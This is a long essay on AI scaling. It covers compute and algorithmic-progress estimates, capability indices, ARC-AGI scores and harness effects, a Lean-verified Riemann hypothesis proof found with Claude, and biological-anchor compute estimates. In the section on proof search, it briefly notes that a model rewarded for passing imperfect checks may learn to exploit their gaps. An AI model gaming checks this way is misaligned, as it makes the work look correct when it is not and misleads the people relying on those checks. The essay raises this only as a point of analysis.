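Accuracy also rises with test-time compute, the compute a model uses to produce an answer. On a set of hard maths problems and two other benchmarks, the rise is roughly a straight line when the number of tokens the model writes is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. If, hypothetically, ten times as many tokens added ten percentage points, going from 50% to 80% would take a thousand times as many, and an answer that cost one cent would cost ten dollars.

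The philosopher Toby Ord has used curves like this to argue that recent progress is more expensive than it looks. Before reinforcement learning, the base model was only slightly below the trained model's line, so much of the trained model's higher score came from writing longer answers. Those answers add a cost every time someone uses the model, whereas developers pay for a pretraining run once and can spread the cost over all their users.

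The main reply is that prices fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that better algorithms make running a model of given ability about three times cheaper each year, and attributes most of this to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. At that rate, a tenfold increase in tokens takes about two years to offset, and a thousandfold increase more than six. Cost also matters less when one success is enough, because a proof or working program can be worth ten thousand attempts if people can then reuse it for free. For everyday work, Ord's argument seems strong, and it fits Achille and Soatto's advice to reward speed as well as accuracy.

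### How much progress came from compute

Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the published results of about 230 language models to estimate how quickly the required compute fell. They added terms to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that make each parameter and token count for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

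Extending this over 2014 to 2023 gives the equivalent of 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million times. The analysis attributes 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. According to the paper, no model in its data directly shows a saving near 22,000-fold, and its method can't separate better algorithms from better data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They removed known improvements from a small transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced compute by a factor of less than ten. Including estimates from other papers for the improvements they couldn't test brought the total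 to a factor of less than 100.

Their explanation is that some improvements save more as compute grows. At a loss of 3.4, a transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM. At a loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it needed about a twenty-ninth. If the gap keeps widening at this rate, the transformer's advantage at 2023 compute levels is 352-fold, even with the compute budget divided as Kaplan and colleagues advised. Switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360. The transformer and the switch to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice, the two changes that depend on scale, account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

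This estimate also relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small change in the slope for LSTMs would change the result a lot. But the experiments are good evidence that an algorithm's value depends on the compute budget, and that an algorithm may be very valuable on a large budget even if it is nearly useless on a small one.

Data is another candidate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newest data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and using the newest model recipe helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Modern collections draw on far more of the web, and for some, developers use a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han caution that careful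 selection may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of many design improvements was to make very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure.

| Estimate | What it measures | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published models up to 2023 | About 2.8 times a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, 2012–2023 | Under 100 times in total |
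| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, extrapolated to 2023 compute | About 2.1 times a year |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks | About 6 times a year (range 1 to 50) |
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | About 1.6 times a year |

The research institute Epoch AI concedes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing some assumptions can alter such estimates almost tenfold, and that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer if most of it is better data. The range of 1 to 50 is wide mainly because Ho, Denain and colleagues had only three model families from which to estimate the effect of extra compute with an unchanged training recipe. In their central estimate, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with no growth in training compute, compared with 0.55 units in total. Algorithms and data would then account for a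 little over half of recent progress, but the plausible share ranges from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better measurements won't produce a single correct percentage. The transformer was a human idea, but most of its benefit appeared only when people trained it with far more compute. Without the idea, the same compute would have achieved much less. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers of one fixed design improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them is always twofold. A limit on compute could also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since some of the best ones look unimpressive in small tests.

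In the units of Levin search, a 3,360-fold saving is less than 12 bits of guidance, and a 22,000-fold saving is about 14 bits. These estimates leave out the guidance models get from human-written text, because every model compared learned from it.

### The trend to September 2026

Epoch AI applies Ho, Denain and colleagues' method to new results in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* give these scores for leading OpenAI models:

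| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year between the last two. In a separate September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. At least on this measure, progress continued after GPT-4.5, although some people took that model's reception as a sign that progress in general was ending.

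Ho, Denain and colleagues had already found signs of the acceleration. In their data, the yearly gain nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. Their method isn't very reliable here, since it also found an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that contained none. But the later scores make a false positive less likely.

The index doesn't show what caused the rise, because over these years developers increased pretraining compute, improved their data, added reinforcement learning and let models think for longer. Its scale is also arbitrary, so a steady rise of 14 points a year could correspond to growing or shrinking gains in usefulness. A single score also hides differences between models. For example, Claude models do better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

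### What a fitted curve can support

A developer who keeps the same design, kind of data and training method can predict the loss of a run that uses many times more compute. Chinchilla shows that this can work across a factor of nearly 200, which is enough to plan a budget. The weak scaling claim has strong support over the range researchers have measured.

Forecasts of capability are much less precise. Ho, Denain and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and converted it into the length of task a model could complete, measured in human working time. Their central estimate was 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also found that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier during that year was a reasoning model.

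That error is a problem for both sides. A sceptic who expected the old curve to flatten would have been further off than someone who extended it. But models rose above the curve because of a change of method that gave them checkable rewards and more time, and according to the strong scaling claim, no new ideas should be needed. A trend in the best models of each year includes the effects of whatever ideas people had that year. Extending it assumes that people will keep having ideas at about the same rate, so even a steady index can't show that compute would have been enough without them.

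The pretraining curves have the opposite limitation. They isolate the combined effect of compute and more text, because the design and the kind of data stay fixed, but they measure only loss. To infer general intelligence from lower loss, a defender still needs Branwen's argument that the last small reductions require reasoning. The loss curve can't confirm this, because the formula has the same shape whether a model lowers its error by reasoning or by learning more shallow rules. The formula also sets no limit on how much text developers can get, but the larger model in the worked example would already need 14 trillion tokens.

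## What frontier AI systems can and cannot do in 2026

The record of individual systems can show more about what caused a gain than a loss curve or the Epoch Capabilities Index can, if one tracks what each system had besides compute.

### ARC-AGI as a test of program search

In 2019 François Chollet, the engineer who created the programming library Keras, released ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles to test whether machines can learn something new from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with red. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

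Each puzzle is a small program search. The rule is a program, and any candidate that fails to reproduce the pairs must be wrong. Some contestants wrote a language of grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, and had a computer try one combination after another. If the language has 100 operations and the rule uses four in a row, there are 100 million candidates, or about 27 bits, which a computer can search easily. A rule with ten operations takes about 66 bits, which is out of reach for an ordinary computer.

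Enumeration of this kind reached up to 50% on the first version of the test, while GPT-4o, answering directly, reached about 5%. GPT-4o had far more compute, but the people who wrote the grid operations knew roughly what sort of rules to expect, which shortened the search. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet pointed out that language models took four years to go from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 5%.

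In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a compute limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute cut the failure rate by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, while the change from GPT-4o to o3 had cut it by about three-quarters. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles and used reinforcement learning to make it write long chains of thought. Chollet guessed at the time that o3 searches through possible chains of thought as a chess program searches through moves. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show whether he was right, but either way, o3's training determined which rules it considered first.

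The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has more complex rules, so fewer of them can be found by enumeration. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a contest on it and that the best score was 24%. The paper calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of 2025. In this loop, a system writes a candidate program for one puzzle and repeatedly revises it using feedback. Unlike in Levin search, a failed attempt helps to choose the next one.

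A system without a neural network can still solve some of these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which evolves short programs that compress the examples and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30 seconds of processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. AlexNot uses next to no compute, so almost all of its success comes from guidance. But Sutton's rule seems to hold here too, since ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in its results for November 2026.

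### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI system that needs 100 actions where this person needed ten gets 1%. The formula makes blind trial and error in the game nearly worthless. Thinking between actions is free, however, so a system can search as long as it likes through an internal model of the game.

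People solved all 135 games, but every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. The foundation planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as the human. A solved level earns at least 4% under that limit, so a score below 1% would mean a model failed nearly everything.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's non-public games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model chooses notes to carry forward from one action to the next and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit in the context window. With this harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

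The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The adapter, which keeps the reasoning, was also cheaper, with its best run costing $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

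An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI itself measured a fivefold increase in the model's score from two settings that retain and condense its reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning mostly discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

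Constantin's headline is only partly right, because the newer model did far better than the older one with either kind of harness. A large part of the gain therefore came from the model.

A harness can also contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University and the foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness built by hand for one game, and it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had already done most of the problem-solving for the first game. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning is more like giving a player a memory, because it adds no information about any game.

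The reasons Astra itself improved are harder to determine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Some games have been public since the launch, and outsiders can't rule out that a developer trained a model on those or on imitations of them, much as OpenAI trained o3 on practice puzzles.

A high score on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In ARC Prize's November results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Inkling's gap is hard to interpret because the results don't include the harness used for each score, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap until OpenAI changed two settings.

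### How Chollet has revised his argument

Chollet's argument against scaling distinguishes skill from intelligence. He argues that a system with enough training data can acquire any particular skill without being able to pick up a new one. On his account, a language model stores a vast number of small programs and retrieves whichever fits the prompt. A larger model stores more of them, but a new problem requires a program that the model has not stored, and assembling one takes search. In 2024 he called language models a dead end for general intelligence. According to Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years.

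He changed part of this view within months. When o3's results came out, he said that it could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before, and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, he said a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence. Scores rose rapidly within half a year.

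Chollet has also changed his position on harnesses. The foundation at first tested every model through the same minimal interface, on the grounds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help. After OpenAI's result with GPT-5.6 Sol, he accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use and nobody developed for the test. He still excludes any harness that contains knowledge of the test.

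ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of grid games tests only a small part of that. Before any model did well on the games, Lukas Donkers, one of their developers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that failing them would prove a model isn't generally intelligent, but passing them wouldn't prove that it is.

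I think the record supports Chollet's account of language models' limits better than his prediction that they would be a dead end. Scaling up models that answer directly did little for ARC scores, and the large gains came with search, feedback and memory, roughly as he had argued. But the systems that made those gains are language models with further training.

ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a compact shorthand it had invented, and then used them to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls this vindication of his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expects it to work best where answers are easy to verify. The finding may also weaken his older argument, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no engineer wrote those symbolic rules into Astra.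 If none did, training produced them, as defenders of scaling said it would.

### Why proof search is program search

Mathematics has the best checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematical statement is a type, which describes what a program must accept and return. A proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a program that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order. Checking a proof means checking that the program has the right type, which is mechanical even when finding the program is very hard.

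A small program called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Checkers other than a proof assistant's kernel let some errors through. A wrong rule can fit all the example pairs in an ARC puzzle, and a program can pass its tests and still have a bug. If training rewards a model for passing such a check, the model may learn to exploit the gaps. A correct kernel accepts only valid proofs, so a machine can try millions of arguments without a person reading any of them. People only have to check that the statement being proved is the one they meant.

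In principle, Levin search could find every provable theorem, but it would take impractically long to find any interesting one. Lean helps a more intelligent search because it can verify each lemma (an intermediate result) separately, which provides the stages in Moravec's design. But Lean can't determine whether a correct lemma brings the final theorem any closer, so a person or a trained model has to judge that.

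### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a large enough number *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

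The zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, a formula that Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 limits the error there to about 1.1 million, and similarly limits it for numbers far too large to check by counting.

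Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of writing a conventional paper. The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for instance, how many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

Within a day, volunteers had checked it. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, state their "full confidence" in the proof. They checked four things:

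1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a weaker one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

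They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Oxford number theorist James Maynard told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

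### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

Alpöge had been planning how to approach the problem since he was a student. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, and a tenfold zero counts as ten. If every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions.

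Stepanov's method uses derivatives to show that a zero is tenfold. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so a proof of the real hypothesis needs a substitute. Alpöge uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. A later analysis by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo divides the argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Together, these constraints can force a number to be zero, as with a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ but smaller than 2¹⁰⁰.

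Accounts differ on who had the key idea. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the chain of transformations and Claude worked out how long it had to be. In Freedom Bunker's account, Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the chain, whose length is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that it bounds. In both accounts, Claude contributed the most at the end. Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He can't have dictated arguments he doesn't yet understand, so at least some of the mathematics must have come from the model.

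The work took about six weeks. A timeline that Claude compiled starts on 6 October with an entry on Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November, when the generalised hypothesis was done. The account of who did what, though not the validity of the proof, depends on the word of Alpöge, an employee of a company that had begun trading on the stock market the day before his announcement. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation.

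### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the first version was a poor measure of the argument's difficulty. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a community project that mapped the code and found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools, many of them established theories not yet in Mathlib. When the project deleted everything that the final theorems didn't use, the code shrank by only about 8%, and the result never compiled.

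On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions of the proof. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanatory notes, and the other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau said he replaced the definitions with their full contents to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across all of it, and then put it back into compact form. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. According to the project's description, Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave direction and advice. Rubinstein checked the compact version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*.

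ITHome quotes an outside developer who said he was also writing a shorter proof and had finished about 70% of it in 35,000 lines, using a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. If this is accurate, shortening the existing proof took little compute.

Even the short version is far beyond blind search. At roughly 40 characters a line, its 76,000 lines come to about 24 million bits, or more than two million if the text could be compressed tenfold. A century of blind search could cover only about 91 bits. The sceptic's arithmetic therefore applies in full, and nearly all of the success must have come from guidance. Mathematicians supplied the literature Claude had learned from, programmers supplied Lean and Mathlib, and Alpöge chose the approach. But by Alpöge's account, unlike in earlier cases, the guidance that turned this into a finished proof came largely from what training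 had put into the model's weights.

Alpöge's contribution may have been decisive even if it was brief, since ruling out 999 of 1,000 approaches at the start would shorten the search a thousandfold. Running the same model on the problem without him, and recording how often it succeeds and at what cost, would measure how much he contributed.

### What remains unsettled about the proof

No mathematician had read the whole proof by the end of November. Rubinstein's explanation had reached 265 pages but lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Other people had produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, both with a lot of help from AI. Root.cz reports some technical criticisms but no serious error.

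The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. These conditions concern recognition and understanding more than correctness, which the checkers have already established with about as much certainty as mathematics allows.

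It is also uncertain how widely the method applies. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. The code for this extension compiles, but it assumes three results as additional axioms, and experts still have to confirm that these match the published theorems.

Some facts about the search that matter to the scaling debate are missing. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge's announcement didn't give the version of Claude. The compute used over the six weeks and the number of failed approaches don't seem to be public either. One success on a famous problem shows what is possible, but it doesn't show how reliably a model can do it without a count of the failures on other problems.

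The successes so far all had something added to compute:

| Success | What people or training added |
|---|---|
| Enumeration on ARC-AGI-1 | A hand-written language of grid operations, and example pairs for testing candidates |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | Human text, reinforcement learning and practice puzzles |
| Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2 | A way to learn from failed candidates |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Human data, reinforcement learning and a harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
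| The Riemann proof | Published mathematics, Lean and Mathlib, and Alpöge's choice of approach |

In every row, the system could also test its ideas quickly and cheaply. The physical world rarely allows this.

### Driving and robots

In November 2026 Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, repeated a long-standing objection that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need vastly more data. A driving system that needed a million hours of recordings, a hypothetical but modest figure, would need 50,000 times as much as the teenager.

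The usual reply is that a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours doesn't start from nothing. A 17-year-old has a brain that evolution shaped for such tasks, and has spent years watching things move and avoiding obstacles on foot or by bicycle. The 20 hours are therefore closer to fine-tuning than to training from random weights. A fair comparison would start with a model already trained on a large amount of video and count only the additional driving data.

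ARC-AGI-3 gives this reply some support. After its pretraining, Astra learned most unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person. So a network can learn a new task from little experience if its earlier training was suitable. But a grid game has simple rules and exact feedback, and it doesn't change while the player thinks. Driving has none of these features, so success in the games doesn't show that current pretraining prepares a network to learn to drive the way childhood prepares a person.

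The objection also depends on what general intelligence requires. If it only requires performing at human level, needing more data just makes training more expensive, and one trained system can drive a whole fleet of cars. If it also requires learning as efficiently as people do, as in ARC Prize's definition, a system that needs thousands of times more data than a person falls short. LeCun's case is strongest for unusual events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, because no amount of recording covers all of them, while a person can handle them by understanding what is happening.

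Robotics has the same difficulty in a more severe form. People have written trillions of words, but they have left no comparable record of the forces in their fingers when they tie a shoelace. A robot can gather this data itself, but only in real time, and its mistakes break things, which someone then has to clean up. An attempt at a proof, by contrast, uses little electricity, and a machine can run thousands at once.

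Simulation solves part of the problem by using compute to generate experience for robots. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Compute replaced practice in the real world, but the hand needed far more practice than any person does, and the method worked only because engineers had written a simulator and varied its physics so that the skill would transfer to a real hand. Soft, wet or crumpled objects are much harder to simulate than a plastic cube.

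Defenders of scaling can argue that robots are at an earlier point on the same curve and will improve as the data grows, and they may well be right. But people will have to produce that data by operating robots or building simulators, so increasing it takes more than buying processors. Robot performance matters less for the definition of general intelligence used here, which covers intellectual tasks, than for ARC Prize's, which covers any human skill.

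### Learning on the job

A language model starts every conversation with the same weights, whereas a new employee keeps learning and is much more useful after a year. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what this implies for AI safety, argues that training a model to imitate people, however closely, can't give it this ability to keep learning.

His argument depends on the difference between knowledge and the process that produces it. Training on human text teaches a network to produce what people write at a given stage of their knowledge. People reach the next stage by learning, which makes lasting changes in their brains. To imitate a year of that learning, a network with fixed weights would have to simulate both the learning process and everything learned so far within its temporary activity.

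Suppose a program learns Go by playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its weights after each one. Another network could train on its games from every stage and copy its moves as a beginner or an expert. But to continue beyond the last stage in its training data, the second network would need to predict how the next million games would change the program's play. The only practical way to find out is to play those games and change some weights.

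A model can store what it learns outside its weights. It can save notes to files or keep its earlier reasoning in its context, which is the text it reads before writing the next token. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping the earlier reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. Some apparent failures to learn are therefore caused by the harness, the software that runs the model.

The Riemann proof is a more impressive example. Over six weeks, Claude and Alpöge added everything they established to a Lean library, and later steps could build on earlier ones. Most scientific knowledge is also stored outside any single brain.

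A defender of Byrnes could reply that notes are not the same as expertise. A surgeon's manual doesn't turn its reader into a surgeon, even if the reader can consult it instantly. Notes also have less room, since a context of a million tokens holds around 30 million bits of text, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 16 trillion bits for storing skill. In the Riemann case, Alpöge took part throughout and may have done some of the remembering. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to external memory, because a lemma can be reused without anyone recalling how to prove it. It is difficult to write down in such a reusable form which of a company's customers a joke will offend.

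The other main reply is that developers don't have to keep the weights fixed. Gradient descent is a method of continual learning, and developers already release updated models every few months. A developer could let a model work for a week, select what went well, and train the model on it overnight. Reinforcement learning already goes beyond imitation in this way. On this view, Byrnes is right about pure imitation, but his point doesn't matter for the systems companies build.

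Engineers do not yet know whether frequent updates would work well enough. New training can overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and a week of one employee's work provides very little data compared with what gradient descent usually needs. Ordinary work also lacks an automatic checker like Lean, so someone has to decide which lessons are correct before the model is trained on them. A direct test would put a system in an unfamiliar job for a year, without engineers adjusting it, and measure whether it keeps improving after the first few weeks or levels off once its notes are full.

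## What evolution and the brain imply about the compute needed

Natural selection produced the human brain without a designer over some 600 million years, starting from animals with a handful of neurons. At least one search process has therefore produced general intelligence. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computation that process used and whether machines would need as much.

### Cotra's estimates

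*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she reasoned that if some amount of compute "trained" the brain, that amount can train a general intelligence. It isn't obvious what counts as training a brain, so Cotra worked through six interpretations.

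The most expensive one counts every operation in every animal brain since the first neurons:

1. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny. Cotra uses nematodes, a group of small worms, as the model, and assumes 10²¹ of them alive at any moment.
3. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so she gives each worm 10,000 FLOP a second. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP a second.
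4. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The lowest estimate of the compute needed counts only what a brain does in one human lifetime. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and takes a billion seconds (32 years) to reach its peak, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Both figures describe how a human mind came about, but the one for evolution is 10¹⁷ times the one for a human lifetime because evolution started with a few cells, while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. If this inherited structure explained the whole gap by shortening the search, it would provide about 56 bits of guidance.

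Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with some sense of faces, edges and the structure of language, which a machine would have to learn. She therefore raised the median for this interpretation a thousandfold, to 10²⁷.

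Three more interpretations start from a network that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her estimate of the data needed to train it depends on the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before it becomes clear whether it did well. The median for training compute is 10³¹ FLOP with a horizon of about half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ with nine hours, and 10³⁸ with a year. For a network of this size, Hoffmann and colleagues' later rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives almost the same figure as the half-minute horizon.

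Cotra gave a probability of about 90% that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. She argued that natural selection wastes computation. Ecology determines the size of animal populations, so they are probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also decides many deaths, which makes survival a noisy test of a design, and engineers could build less noisy tests.

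### How firm the evolutionary figure is

When rough guesses are multiplied together, the result can be more accurate than one might expect, because the errors partly cancel. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes these errors as a random walk on a logarithmic scale. If each of Cotra's three inputs is typically off by a factor of ten, their product is typically off by a factor of about 50, which matters little for a number like 10⁴¹.

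Counting the wrong things would matter more. The same essay objects that nematode worms make up over 90% of the total, although their thinking had no bearing on how humans evolved, and argues that this undermines the whole method. The objection is partly fair. Cotra uses the worms as stand-ins for humans' small ancestors, but nematodes are a huge group of species, and no single line of ancestors is likely to have been so numerous. This makes the figure too high, but that is acceptable for an upper limit.

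Other omissions make the evolutionary estimate too low. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. A commenter on Sempere's post replied that the environment need not account for most of the compute, since an AI system could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. This is plausible, but someone would have to find simple games that reward general intelligence, a step that natural evolution did not require.

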